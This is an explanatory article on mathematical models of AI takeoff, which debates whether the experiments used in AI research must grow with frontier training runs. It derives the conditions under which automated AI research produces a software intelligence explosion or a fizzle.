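# Whether experiments must grow with frontier training runs in models of AI takeoff

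## How takeoff models turn research inputs into software progress

Models of AI takeoff describe mathematically how the pace of AI progress might change once AI systems can do AI research themselves. Economists and forecasters build them much like models of economic growth, with researchers and computer chips as inputs and better AI as the output. The better AI then adds to the research workforce. Much of the debate concerns the software intelligence explosion, a scenario in which AI systems keep improving AI algorithms, each improvement speeds up the next, and progress accelerates even though the stock of chips is fixed. In the opposite scenario, called a fizzle, software progress slows down even though AI has automated the research.

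Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research nonprofit Forethought, estimates that the compute used for one frontier training run could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of the finished model, and many millions within a few years. A lab with that many AI researchers would have plenty of ideas, but it would still have to test them. Suppose it has 100,000 chips for experiments, the same number as last year. A staff of 1,000 humans would have 100 chips each, while a staff of a million AI systems would have a tenth of a chip each. The AI staff could still test a great deal if small runs teach enough, but hardly more than the lab tested last year if a useful experiment has to be close in size to the largest training runs.

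### Software efficiency and the uses of compute

Software efficiency, written A, measures how much less compute a developer needs to reach a given AI capability than at some reference date. Doubling A halves the compute needed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed to train a language model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. By this measure, A rose 700-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year.

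Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by A. A laboratory that keeps the same chips and raises A tenfold can train a model that would previously have required ten times as many chips. Many advances let AI systems do new things instead of doing old things with less compute. Eth and Davidson include these in A by convention, counting a new capability as a doubling of software if it adds as much to AI's cognitive output as a doubling of efficiency would.

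The models need to distinguish three uses of physical compute. Experiment compute (K_res) is what a developer uses to test ideas. Frontier training compute (K_tra) goes into its largest final training run. Inference compute (K_inf) runs finished models, either for customers or as the developer's own AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI devoted about 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

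### The law of motion

The equation at the centre of most of these models comes from the economics of growth. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call it the Jones law of motion, after a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones, and survey the ways of estimating it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write it for AI research like this:

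dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K_res, L)^λ

The left side of the equation is the rate at which software efficiency improves. L is cognitive labour, the thinking that goes into research. The function F combines L with experiment compute into a single measure of research effort, and the constant θ converts that effort into progress.

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work among researchers working in parallel. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the economists' term for it, the stepping-on-toes parameter. When λ is below 1, doubling research effort less than doubles the pace of progress. With λ = 0.5, for example, doubling the effort makes progress about 1.4 times as fast.

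The exponent φ captures what past progress does to the difficulty of further progress. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the equation into one for the growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = θ · A^(φ−1) · F^λ

If φ is below 1, the middle term shrinks as A rises, so the same effort produces a smaller percentage improvement each year because researchers have already found the easier improvements. With φ = 0.5, a fourfold rise in A halves the growth rate from a given effort.

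The two exponents combine into the returns to software research, r = λ/(1−φ), which is the number of times software efficiency A doubles for each doubling of research effort F. For A to grow at a steady percentage rate, F^λ must grow fast enough to offset the shrinking A^(φ−1), which happens when A's growth rate is r times F's. The example values above, λ = 0.5 and φ = 0.5, give r = 1, so each doubling of A requires a doubling of effort.

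### Labour that grows with the software

While humans did all the research, L was a headcount, and it grew when a laboratory hired people. Automation ties it to A. Suppose an AI system can stand in for a human researcher, and running one such system takes c units of compute at the reference date. Whitfill and Wu then write

L = H + A · K_inf/c

where H is the remaining human labour. When A doubles, each AI researcher needs half as much compute to run, so the same inference chips hold twice as many of them. The laboratory with a million AI researchers has two million without buying anything. (The equation takes for granted that progress in training models more cheaply also makes them cheaper to run. These are separate achievements, though Eth and Davidson judge that both kinds of efficiency have doubled roughly every six months.)

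Eth and Davidson illustrate the loop with a toy laboratory whose hardware can run one AI, which writes one research paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles and the same hardware can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, two AIs need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months. Progress then slows even though the workforce doubles each time. If the second doubling takes only three papers, two AIs finish it in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. In terms of r, a threefold rise in difficulty per doubling corresponds to about 0.6, and a 1.5-fold rise to about 1.7. Progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows when it is below 1, provided that labour is the only input that matters.

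Estimates of r fall on both sides of that line, but most are above it. Eth and Davidson report central estimates from the research institute Epoch AI of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.4 for computer vision (with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4) and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation would affect the whole economy, uses a default of 1.25, based on the survey by Erdil and colleagues.

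These numbers may be much too high for a laboratory with fixed chips. The vision estimate measures effort by the number of researchers, but the supply of compute was growing quickly over the same years, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the extra compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises the same problem about existing estimates of r in general. Eth and Davidson make a rough allowance for it, using their judgement to cut their best guess for r from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2 once hardware stops growing. A better correction requires a model to specify what compute contributes to research, which is the purpose of F.

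### Substitutes, complements and the speed ceiling

The usual choice for F is a production function with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

F = [γ · K_res^ρ + (1−γ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets the relative importance of compute. The exponent ρ is related to the elasticity of substitution σ by the formula ρ = (σ−1)/σ. Economists usually report σ, which is the percentage by which a cost-minimising firm raises its ratio of compute to labour when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute.

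When σ is above 1 (ρ positive), the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for missing compute. When σ is below 1 (ρ negative), they are complements, and the scarcer input limits output. At σ = 1 (ρ = 0), the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, K_res^γ · L^(1−γ), where extra labour always helps but with diminishing returns.

Complements impose a ceiling on speed, which Davidson calculated in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Set today's compute and today's labour both to 1, give them equal weights, and take ρ = −0.2. With compute fixed, the formula becomes

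F = [0.5 + 0.5 · L^(−0.2)]^(−5)

As labour grows, L^(−0.2) shrinks to 0.25 at a thousand times today's labour and 0.06 at a million times. In the limit it reaches zero, leaving 0.5^(−5) = 2^5 = 32. An unlimited supply of perfect researchers working in today's laboratories would therefore speed up software progress at most 32-fold. The table gives this ceiling for several values of ρ, along with the pace of progress the formula yields for finite increases in labour.

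| ρ | σ | Pace at 1,000 times today's labour | Pace at 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2x | 2x | 2x |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5x | 6x | 6x |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10x | 24x | 32x |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18x | 109x | 1,024x |
| 0 | 1 | 32x | 1,000x | none |

Small changes in ρ near zero have large effects in the long run. Davidson argues that values between −0.2 and 0 give similar results in the early stages, up to about a thousandfold increase in labour, but the results are similar only up to about a tenfold increase. At a thousandfold, the formula gives 10x for ρ = −0.2 and 32x for ρ = 0.

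The ceiling also depends on giving compute and labour equal weights. At ρ = −0.4, a weight of one quarter on compute raises the ceiling from 6x to 32x, and a weight of three quarters lowers it to 2x, though Davidson treats the weight as the less important parameter. He also treats F as the pace of progress, which amounts to setting λ = 1. With λ = 0.5, the 32x ceiling would fall to less than 6x. The ceiling applies to speed at today's level of software. Once research is close to it, more labour adds almost nothing, while A^(φ−1) keeps shrinking as software improves, so the growth rate falls.

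### Where the dispute began

Davidson was answering an objection from Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Epoch's researchers accepted that a software explosion would be about as likely as not if researcher effort were the only input, but they thought it most likely was not the only one. They argued that research also needs data from experiments, and that AI has both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress of any software field, each around three- to fourfold a year. This match suggests that experiments matter, but the researchers conceded that it doesn't show how far thinking can replace them.

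*Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2014) estimated σ between labour and capital in US manufacturing at about 0.7. Epoch AI argued that if research inputs were this complementary, a software explosion would stop before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson could not see where the tenfold figure came from, and offered the sixfold ceiling at ρ = −0.4 as his reconstruction of the reasoning. The published version of the paper (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) slightly strengthens the sceptics' case by giving a range of 0.5 to 0.7, which implies ceilings of only 2x to 5x under equal weights.

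In an April 2025 reply, Davidson gave little weight to the estimate from manufacturing. Studies of this kind typically observe the ratio of labour to capital varying by a factor of about two, while an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. And a washing-machine factory has no counterpart to trying an idea at small scale first. These objections are fair, but they weaken the sceptics' estimate without supplying a better one. Davidson's preferred range for ρ, −0.2 to 0, rests on his sense, partly from talking to AI researchers, that a ceiling below 10x is implausible and one below 30x doubtful.

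Another of Davidson's replies keeps ρ the same but changes the input from compute to experiments. He pointed out that researchers want compute because it lets them run experiments, and that experiments need less compute as software improves. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. An explosion would then multiply the laboratory's experiments along with its researchers, so the input that the sceptics had held fixed would grow.

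He also anticipated the objection that researchers may need near-frontier experiments, which use a substantial share of the laboratory's compute, say 1%. Better software doesn't increase the number of those. Whitfill and Wu later fitted spending data under both definitions of an experiment and got opposite answers about whether labour and compute are substitutes, so the dispute over σ became one about what counts as an experiment. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues (Whitfill and Wu among them) still called those findings inconclusive, and listed as unknown whether the need for experiment compute rises with the size of training runs.

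## Three ways to count experiments

The law of motion requires a measure of experimental input to research. This can be the raw amount of experiment compute, the number of experiments it can support at a fixed level of capability, or the number it can support near the frontier. Once software improves, these measures grow at different rates, even if the laboratory's stock of chips stays fixed.

The simplest way to count experiments is by raw compute. The input to F is K_res itself, as in Whitfill and Wu's baseline equation, and doubling A does not change this input.

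The fixed-capability rule formalizes Davidson's reply to Epoch AI. It defines an experiment as training or testing a model of a given capability, such as GPT-2's. The input is A · K_res, which doubles whenever A does.

The near-frontier rule ties the size of an experiment to the size of the largest training run. Whitfill and Wu write the number of experiments as

E = x · K_res / K_tra

K_res/K_tra is the number of full frontier runs the laboratory could do with its experiment compute. The extrapolation factor x is how many times smaller than a frontier run an experiment can be and still be informative. If A doubles while the chips and x stay fixed, the right-hand side doesn't change, so the laboratory can run the same number of experiments as before.

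### Why software drops out

It may seem odd that better software buys no extra experiments. The reason is that A enters the calculation twice. The laboratory's effective compute for experiments is A · K_res. The effective size of its frontier run is A · K_tra, and a useful experiment has to be at least 1/x of that. Dividing the total by the size of one experiment gives

E = (A · K_res) / (A · K_tra / x) = x · K_res / K_tra

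Doubling A doubles the effective compute of the experiment chips, but it also doubles the effective size of the frontier run. If experiments must stay in proportion to the frontier run, each one must double in effective size too, so the chips can run the same number of experiments as before. This holds only if the software gain is the same for experiments and frontier runs, as Whitfill and Wu assume.

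Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 units of experiment compute a year and uses another 1,000 units on its frontier run. An experiment at 1% of frontier size is informative, so x is 100 and a near-frontier experiment uses 10 units. A fixed-capability experiment also uses 10 units at the start. The table gives the annual research input under each rule after various changes.

| Change from the start | Raw compute | Fixed-capability experiments | Near-frontier experiments |
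|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 units | 100 | 100 |
| A rises tenfold | 1,000 units | 1,000 | 100 |
| K_tra rises tenfold | 1,000 units | 100 | 10 |
| K_res and K_tra both rise tenfold | 10,000 units | 1,000 | 100 |

With A ten times higher, the fixed-capability experiment needs one unit of compute instead of ten. The near-frontier experiment still needs ten, but it produces a model as good as one that would have needed 100 units with the old software. If the laboratory instead makes its frontier run ten times larger and buys no extra chips for experiments, a near-frontier experiment needs 100 units and the laboratory can run only ten. In the last row, the laboratory expands everything in step, so it has ten times the chips but can run no more near-frontier experiments than before.

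### How small a useful experiment can be

Whitfill and Wu explain x using the example of a laboratory whose experiment compute equals its frontier training compute. The laboratory can run one experiment at frontier size. If it can extrapolate accurately from runs at 1/1000 of that size, it can run 1,000 experiments on the same chips, and x is 1,000.

They add that the value of x does not really matter as long as it is fixed, because a constant x multiplies the number of experiments by the same factor before and after any change. If x were 1,000 instead of 100, every entry in the table's last column would be ten times larger, but the tenfold rise in A would still add no experiments. A laboratory that discovers a better method of extrapolation gets a one-time increase in experiments, after which the count is flat again.

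Whitfill and Wu's example of a fixed x is a world where AI systems are no better at extrapolating than humans. But x could keep rising if AI systems kept getting better at it. If AI researchers could learn from runs at 0.1% of frontier size what humans learn from runs at 1%, the laboratory in the example would have 1,000 near-frontier experiments instead of 100, on the same chips. In his note for Forethought, Davidson answers the near-frontier objection by suggesting that laboratories might extrapolate from experiments that use smaller and smaller fractions of their compute. Cognitive labour would then enter the equation twice, as L and through x.

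AI researchers themselves don't know how far this could go. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, a set of interviews, they said that abundant AI labour might eliminate subtle bugs, stop experiments early and make every experiment as informative as the best ones are today. Some thought the effect would be small and others thought it could be very significant. They expected larger gains for small experiments, whose cost is mostly the time spent coding them, but were uncertain how far many small experiments could replace large ones. (Fixing bugs and stopping early would save compute at any size, so these gains could raise the number of useful experiments even if x never changed.)

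Shrinking experiments also stops helping at some point. Davidson described this limit in the discussion below Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), a post that compares imaginary AI companies with slower and faster staff. He wrote that if compute can ever be a hard bottleneck, then below some size, researchers must learn a tenth as much from an experiment a tenth as large. Ten small experiments are then worth one large one, and x stops rising.

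### The tracking exponent

The fixed-capability and near-frontier rules are the two ends of a range. In between, useful experiments might have to grow as the frontier grows, but more slowly. The tracking exponent, τ, measures how closely their growth matches the frontier's. It was created for this reference and does not come from the literature.

Suppose the effective size of a useful experiment rises in proportion to (A · K_tra)^τ, so that a 1% increase in the effective size of the frontier run raises the required size of an experiment by τ%. Dividing the effective compute for experiments by that size gives

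count = (A · K_res) / (A · K_tra)^τ = A^(1−τ) · K_res / K_tra^τ

with every quantity measured relative to the reference date and constant factors left out. Setting τ = 0 gives A · K_res, the fixed-capability rule. Setting τ = 1 gives K_res/K_tra, the near-frontier rule with a constant x. At τ = 0.5, a tenfold rise in A multiplies the count by about 3.2, so the laboratory in the example would go from 100 experiments to 316. A tenfold rise in K_tra would leave it with 32. At τ = 0.9, doubling A adds only 7% to the count.

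If τ is below 1, experiments become a smaller fraction of the frontier run as A rises. In the example they start at 1/100. After a tenfold rise in A, they are 1/316 of the frontier run if τ is 0.5, and 1/1,000 if τ is 0. After a millionfold rise in A with τ at 0, the laboratory would be learning from experiments one hundred-millionth the size of its frontier run. Anyone who applies the fixed-capability rule to a long software explosion must assume that runs this small remain informative, or that the laboratory does not need to know how its methods behave at the frontier.

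No value of τ gives the raw-compute rule, which uses K_res alone, because removing A from the formula requires τ = 1 and removing K_tra requires τ = 0. If training runs in a model never change in size, raw compute and the near-frontier count grow at the same rate and are easy to confuse. Their growth rates differ when K_tra changes, as it has throughout the history of the field.

### Which rule fits AI research

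Davidson complained in the same discussion that people who expected a compute bottleneck had been vague about its mathematical form. He had started with raw compute because it was the simplest way to make their claim precise. Whitfill and Wu go beyond it because, under the raw-compute rule, the compute needed per researcher doesn't depend on the size of frontier models. A laboratory working on a successor to GPT-2 would need as much compute per researcher as one working on a successor to GPT-4.

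The choice of measure also affects how much can be inferred from past progress. Greenblatt and Lifland doubted that today's balance of labour and compute was special, because research in 2025 used over ten million times as much compute as research at the time of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Davidson replied that the number of near-frontier experiments had not grown over that period. Researchers kept making progress despite the large change in raw compute, but if near-frontier experiments are the right measure, their conditions changed much less, and that history is a weaker guide to what a sudden, large increase in AI researchers would do.

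The fixed-capability rule is attractive because experiments on quite capable models could come to need little compute. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a company with advanced algorithms that can train a model at roughly the level of GPT-4 in about 15,000 hours on one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. That is about a week on 100 chips, so a company with 100,000 chips free for experiments could train a thousand such models every week. Each model would be worse than GPT-4 at predicting the next word of a text, but would make up for it in other ways and perform similarly on practical tasks.

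The company would learn something from a thousand new versions of GPT-4, but it might not learn what it needs to know about a much more capable successor. Davidson doubted that researchers could have developed tool use or reasoning models from any number of experiments at the scale of GPT-2, because models that small aren't capable enough to give a signal. A rule under which the number of experiments grows as software improves has to discount those that are no longer relevant to the next model.

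### Whether experiments get cheaper as fast as researchers do

The fixed-capability rule uses a single A for both inputs, although they depend on different kinds of efficiency. The number of AI researchers depends on how much compute it takes to run finished models, whereas most experiments so far have been closer to training. A more careful model would use separate efficiencies for experiments, A_exp, and cognitive labour, A_cog, making the inputs A_exp · K_res and A_cog · K_inf. If A_cog rose tenfold while A_exp rose threefold, the laboratory would have ten times the researchers but only three times the experiments with the same compute.

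Eth and Davidson reported similar past rates for training and inference, and there are two other reasons to expect the gap to be modest. An experiment that tests a small change to a model's architecture or data is itself a training run, so whatever reduces the compute needed for training at small and large sizes should also reduce the compute needed for the experiment. Laboratories may also use more of their experiment compute to run models, for instance to generate training data, and those experiments would benefit from more efficient inference. The two rates may still differ, so a model with a single A can overstate how fast the number of experiments grows, even if every experiment at a fixed capability remains useful.

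### Freezing the frontier

The number of near-frontier experiments stays flat only if the laboratory chooses to keep its frontier run at the same physical size. It could instead freeze the frontier, an option Davidson endorses, and train models of the same capability with less compute as its software improves. In the worked example, a tenfold software improvement would shrink the frontier run from 1,000 units to 100 and a near-frontier experiment from ten units to one, so the laboratory could run 1,000 experiments instead of 100. When A · K_tra is constant, near-frontier experiments are the same as fixed-capability experiments, and their number rises in proportion to A whatever the value of τ.

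Greenblatt suggested a more drastic version in the discussion of the slow-corporations post. An automated company could aim for a training run of roughly 10^25 arithmetic operations, perhaps a thousand times less compute than it would otherwise use, which would leave enough compute for many experiments near that size. He estimated that the smaller run would set the company back by a bit over four years of algorithmic progress. (At the 2.5-fold annual improvement that Cunningham and colleagues report, making up a factor of a thousand would take about seven and a half years.) Davidson thought the strategy plausible. He saw no reason for a laboratory not to work with runs of 10^26 operations instead of 10^27 if that let it progress 100 times faster. Software improving 2.5-fold a year would make up for a tenfold smaller run in two and a half years, or in nine days at 100 times that pace.

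These calculations omit a drawback of freezing the frontier. The laboratory's models become cheaper and more numerous, but no more capable. To get a more capable model, the laboratory must eventually use its software gains for a run of greater effective size. If A has risen a thousandfold in the meantime, a run on the original number of chips would have a thousand times the effective size of anything the laboratory has trained, and its researchers would have to trust that methods developed on the smaller models still work. Under the near-frontier rule, that extrapolation is unreliable. Freezing the frontier therefore postpones the problem, though a much larger AI workforce would then be available to work on it.

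Greenblatt answered that the methods don't have to carry over perfectly. A company that has optimised its algorithms at a smaller size would still gain by scaling them up, though less than if it had optimised them at the larger size. He argued that freezing would fail only if the returns to work at the smaller size also diminished quickly.

### What "frontier" refers to

Greenblatt also asked why the size of today's training runs should matter. He was interested in reaching milestones such as fully automated AI research. If a milestone requires a certain amount of effective compute, experiments have to be informative about models of that size, and this year's largest run matters only because it indicates how close companies are to the milestone.

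Suppose the laboratory in the example wants to train a model that would take a million units of compute with its present software, and experiments at 1% of that size are informative. Each experiment would take 10,000 units, ten times the laboratory's annual compute budget for experiments. After a tenfold rise in A, an experiment takes 1,000 units and the laboratory can run one a year. After a hundredfold rise, it can run ten a year. The number of experiments rises in proportion to A because the target does not change, so this is the fixed-capability rule with a demanding capability.

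The argument works best for a single milestone. In a software explosion, a laboratory would pass one milestone after another, and if it always wants to know how to build the next, larger model, the relevant size increases each time. The rule that applies may therefore change, with experiments needing less compute as the laboratory approaches full automation and then more as it pursues more capable systems.

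Greenblatt objected to the view that relevance moves with the frontier, pointing out that a strong version of it would make all algorithmic progress so far irrelevant to a powerful AI trained with 10 to 100 times more compute than current models. The strong version can't be entirely right, because developers still use the transformer, the 2017 network design that underlies most language models, after enormous increases in scale. But software gains could accumulate from one generation of models to the next even if each further gain requires a larger experiment than the last.

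A model can represent the growing compute needed per experiment through τ, which makes experiments scarcer, or through φ, which makes each unit of research effort less productive as A rises. If a study estimated φ from years when experiments were growing, and measured effort by headcount or raw compute, its φ already includes some of this effect. A modeller who uses that φ and also assumes that experiments must be near-frontier in scale counts part of the effect twice.

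## When the choice decides between a fizzle and an explosion

The rule for counting experiments affects a takeoff model through a single exponent. Suppose AI systems do all the research and the stock of chips never grows. Software efficiency A is then the only quantity in the law of motion that still changes, and after enough progress the equation comes down to one power of A:

dA/dt = k · A^n

Dividing dA/dt by A gives the growth rate, k · A^(n−1). If n is above 1, every improvement raises the growth rate, and A reaches infinity in a finite time. If n is exactly 1, A grows at a steady percentage rate. If n is below 1, the growth rate falls as software improves, which is a fizzle. Cunningham and colleagues state the test for any number of feedback loops. For an explosion, a 1% rise in A must raise dA/dt by more than 1%, counting every loop through which A affects its own improvement.

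No real software becomes infinitely efficient, so an explosion here means growth that accelerates until it reaches a limit that the equation doesn't include. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) guesses that software could improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after the first AI that can fully automate AI research.

### The published conditions

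Whitfill and Wu work out the exponent for the case where the experimental input is raw compute, which stays constant if the stock of chips does. Labour is H + A · K_inf/c, so as A grows, the human part, H, becomes negligible and labour rises in proportion to A. How much this raises research effort, F, depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ.

If σ is below 1, fixed compute imposes a ceiling on F. However fast labour grows, F ends up nearly constant, and A^φ is the only power of A left on the right-hand side. An explosion then requires

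φ > 1

If σ equals 1, F is K_res^γ · L^(1−γ), so it grows as A^(1−γ). The law of motion raises F to the power λ, which adds (1−γ)λ to the exponent, and the condition is

φ + (1−γ)λ > 1

If σ is above 1, abundant labour makes up for the missing compute and F eventually grows in proportion to A. The condition becomes

φ + λ > 1

As long as φ is below 1, this last condition is the same as r > 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also uses it, written as λ > β, where β = 1−φ. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual historical test of it, which is whether the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research inputs that produced it.

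The condition for complements, φ above 1, is far harder to meet. It would mean that past discoveries make further percentage gains easier to find, so a fixed team of human researchers could produce an explosion without any AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible. In practice, then, progress fizzles if the inputs are complements and the experimental input stays constant.

### Letting the number of experiments grow

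The near-frontier count leads to the same three conditions as raw compute, because A cancels out of it and the chips are fixed. The fixed-capability count grows with A, so it leads to different conditions. The tracking exponent τ covers both counts and the cases in between. With fixed chips, the number of useful experiments grows as A^(1−τ), so extending the conditions only requires counting powers of A again.

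When labour and experiments are complements, the scarcer input limits F. Labour grows as A and experiments grow as A^(1−τ), so experiments are the scarcer input whenever τ is above 0. F then grows as A^(1−τ), and an explosion requires φ + λ(1−τ) > 1.

At σ = 1, experiments contribute γ(1−τ) to the exponent of F and labour contributes 1−γ, which sum to 1−γτ. The condition for an explosion is therefore φ + λ(1−γτ) > 1. If experiments and labour are substitutes (σ > 1), F follows the faster-growing input, which is labour, and τ drops out of the condition.

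| | τ = 0 (fixed capability) | τ between 0 and 1 | τ = 1 (near-frontier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ below 1 | φ + λ > 1 | φ + λ(1−τ) > 1 | φ > 1 |
| σ = 1 | φ + λ > 1 | φ + λ(1−γτ) > 1 | φ + (1−γ)λ > 1 |
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | φ + λ > 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

The right-hand column reproduces Whitfill and Wu's conditions. In the left-hand column, the condition does not depend on σ. If experiments multiply as fast as researchers do, neither input runs short, so it does not matter whether one can replace the other.

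So the counting rule doesn't affect whether progress fizzles or explodes if labour and experiments are substitutes, and neither does σ if the compute needed per experiment falls in full proportion to the rise in A. The sceptical case requires both that labour and experiments are complements and that experiments have to grow with the frontier.

### How much tracking an explosion can survive

For complements, setting φ + λ(1−τ) equal to 1 and solving for τ gives the value at which acceleration turns into slowdown:

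τ* = 1 − (1−φ)/λ = 1 − 1/r

Software progress accelerates below τ* and fizzles above it. At σ = 1 the threshold is τ*/γ, which is higher because labour can partly make up for the shortage.

The last column of the table translates these thresholds into experiment sizes. On fixed chips, a useful experiment shrinks as a fraction of the frontier run in proportion to A^(1−τ). Assuming a useful experiment starts at 1% of the frontier run, the column shows how small it would have to be after a thousandfold rise in A, while still being informative, to keep progress from slowing down under complements.

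| r | τ* with complements | Threshold at σ = 1, γ = 0.5 | Experiment size after a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.003% of a frontier run |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.01% |
| 3 | 0.67 | none: accelerates at any τ | 0.1% |

An r of 1.2 is enough for an explosion if labour is the only input that matters, but if labour and compute are complements, an explosion at that r requires that experiments grow very little. Researchers would have to learn from runs about 300 times smaller, relative to the frontier, than the ones they started with. At r = 3, the runs would only have to become ten times smaller relative to the frontier.

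The r in this formula is λ/(1−φ). Forethought's median estimate uses λ = 0.6 and φ = 0.75, so r is 2.4 and τ* is 0.58. Forethought also reports a parameter called r_cog, with a median of 1.2, which is easy to mistake for r. It already includes a discount for compute, because it is λ/(1−φ) multiplied by labour's weight in research, which the median case sets at 0.5. Using r_cog in the formula would wrongly give a τ* of 0.17.

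The same median case assumes σ = 1 and constant compute for experiments, so n is 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.05, and progress accelerates slowly. If σ were anything below 1 and everything else stayed the same, n would eventually fall to 0.75 and progress would fizzle.

### Growth paths under three values of τ

An example shows how far apart the outcomes can be. Take complements in the limit where labour is so abundant that experiments alone hold research back. Let φ and λ both be 0.6, which makes r = 1.5 and n = 1.2 − 0.6τ. Suppose A starts out tripling each year, so its initial growth rate g is ln 3, or about 1.10. Integrating dA/dt = g · A^n from A = 1 gives the time needed to reach any level of A:

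t = (A^(1−n) − 1) / ((1−n) · g)

When n = 1 the formula becomes t = ln A / g. These are illustrative values, not a forecast.

| τ | n | Time to a thousandfold gain | Doubling time at that point | Time for the next thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 3.4 years | 1.9 months | 10 months |
| 0.33 | 1.0 | 6.3 years | 7.6 months | 6.3 years |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 9.1 years | 15 months | 18 years |
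| 1 | 0.6 | 34 years | 10 years | about 535 years |

The row for τ = 0.33 shows the tipping value, where A keeps tripling every year. At τ = 0, A would reach infinity after 4.6 years. At τ = 1, progress has nearly stopped by the time of the thousandfold gain, when there are far more AI researchers than at the start but hardly any more experiments for them to run.

At τ = 0.5 the laboratory is in the fizzle case, but it would take years of data to notice. Its growth rate halves as its software improves a thousandfold, and an observer could easily attribute the slowdown to a few disappointing projects.

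A faster start shortens every path by the same proportion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites estimates that software improvements double training efficiency about every 4.5 months, or slightly more than sixfold a year. At that starting rate, a thousandfold gain would take about 2.0 years at τ = 0, 5.4 years at τ = 0.5 and 20 years at τ = 1.

### Why a fizzle can begin with a burst

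The example starts from today's pace, but automation would probably change that pace. Forethought imagines replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in cognitive labour. With σ = 1 and the median values above, having 30 times as many researchers working in parallel speeds up software progress by a factor of 2.8. Thinking 30 times as fast speeds it up by a further factor of 5.5, a larger gain because it doesn't involve the duplicated work that λ penalises. Together, these changes make software progress 15 times as fast, before any feedback from better software. Forethought compares this figure with surveys of researchers and other estimates, and settles on a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8.

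The pace of progress can also jump when the inputs are complements, but only up to the speed ceiling. At ρ = −0.2 with equal weights, F can rise at most 32-fold, so with λ = 0.6 the pace of progress can rise at most eightfold. If the laboratory gets that whole increase at once and then fizzles with τ = 1, each time in the last row of the example shrinks by a factor of eight. The thousandfold gain then takes 4.2 years instead of 34, which is less than the 6.3 years it would have taken at a constant rate of tripling.

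Progress on this path slows from the first day but stays above its old rate for two years. In that time A rises about 181-fold, compared with ninefold at the old rate. Governments and competitors might reasonably call this an explosion, even though it counts as a fizzle under the equation.

(The eightfold jump assumes unlimited labour. A 900-fold increase would raise the pace only about fourfold at ρ = −0.2.)

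A fizzle can also begin with real acceleration. The conditions for complements describe the limit, in which experiments have become the only constraint. Before that, labour still counts for something. Let s be the percentage by which F rises when the number of experiments rises by 1%. Progress is then accelerating at a given moment if

φ + λ(1 − τ·s) > 1, or equivalently τ·s < 1 − 1/r

This expression covers every condition in the table, since s approaches 1 with complements, equals γ at σ = 1, and approaches 0 with substitutes. With complements, s rises towards 1 as labour becomes more abundant, so the inequality can hold at first and later fail.

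With r = 3, τ = 1 and equal weights, s starts at 0.5, and progress accelerates until s reaches two-thirds. At ρ = −0.4, s gets there once labour has grown about sixfold. At ρ = −0.2 it takes a 32-fold increase, and at ρ = −0.1 a thousandfold increase. If r is 2 or below with these weights, automation produces a jump in progress but no acceleration after it.

Cunningham and colleagues describe another kind of temporary acceleration, which they call a growth spurt. AI may be good at improving some algorithms and poor at improving others. If a laboratory's costs come from two processes and AI makes only one cheaper, the other soon accounts for nearly all the cost, and further gains in the first hardly matter. Some algorithms are also close to their limits. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already achieves half of the chip's possible speed, it can at most double in speed.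 Either effect could end an acceleration even if experiments were plentiful, so a slowdown alone would not show that a shortage of experiments caused it.

### Separate efficiencies for experiments and researchers

Every condition so far uses a single A. Davidson and Whitfill worked out what happens without that simplification in an online exchange about Whitfill and Wu's model. Davidson had objected that requiring φ > 1 for complements was too strict, because φ only needs to be above 0 if experiments multiply along with researchers. He left out the exponent λ, which is the same as setting it to 1, so his condition is the φ + λ > 1 in the left-hand column of the table.

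Another participant doubted that experiments would become cheaper as quickly as cognitive labour, so Davidson proposed a separate equation for each efficiency, A_exp and A_cog. With λ restored, the equations are

dA_exp/dt = A_exp^φ_exp · F(A_exp · K_res, A_cog · K_inf)^λ

dA_cog/dt = A_cog^φ_cog · F(A_exp · K_res, A_cog · K_inf)^λ

Both kinds of efficiency benefit from the same research effort, but each has its own φ, so one may become harder to improve sooner than the other.

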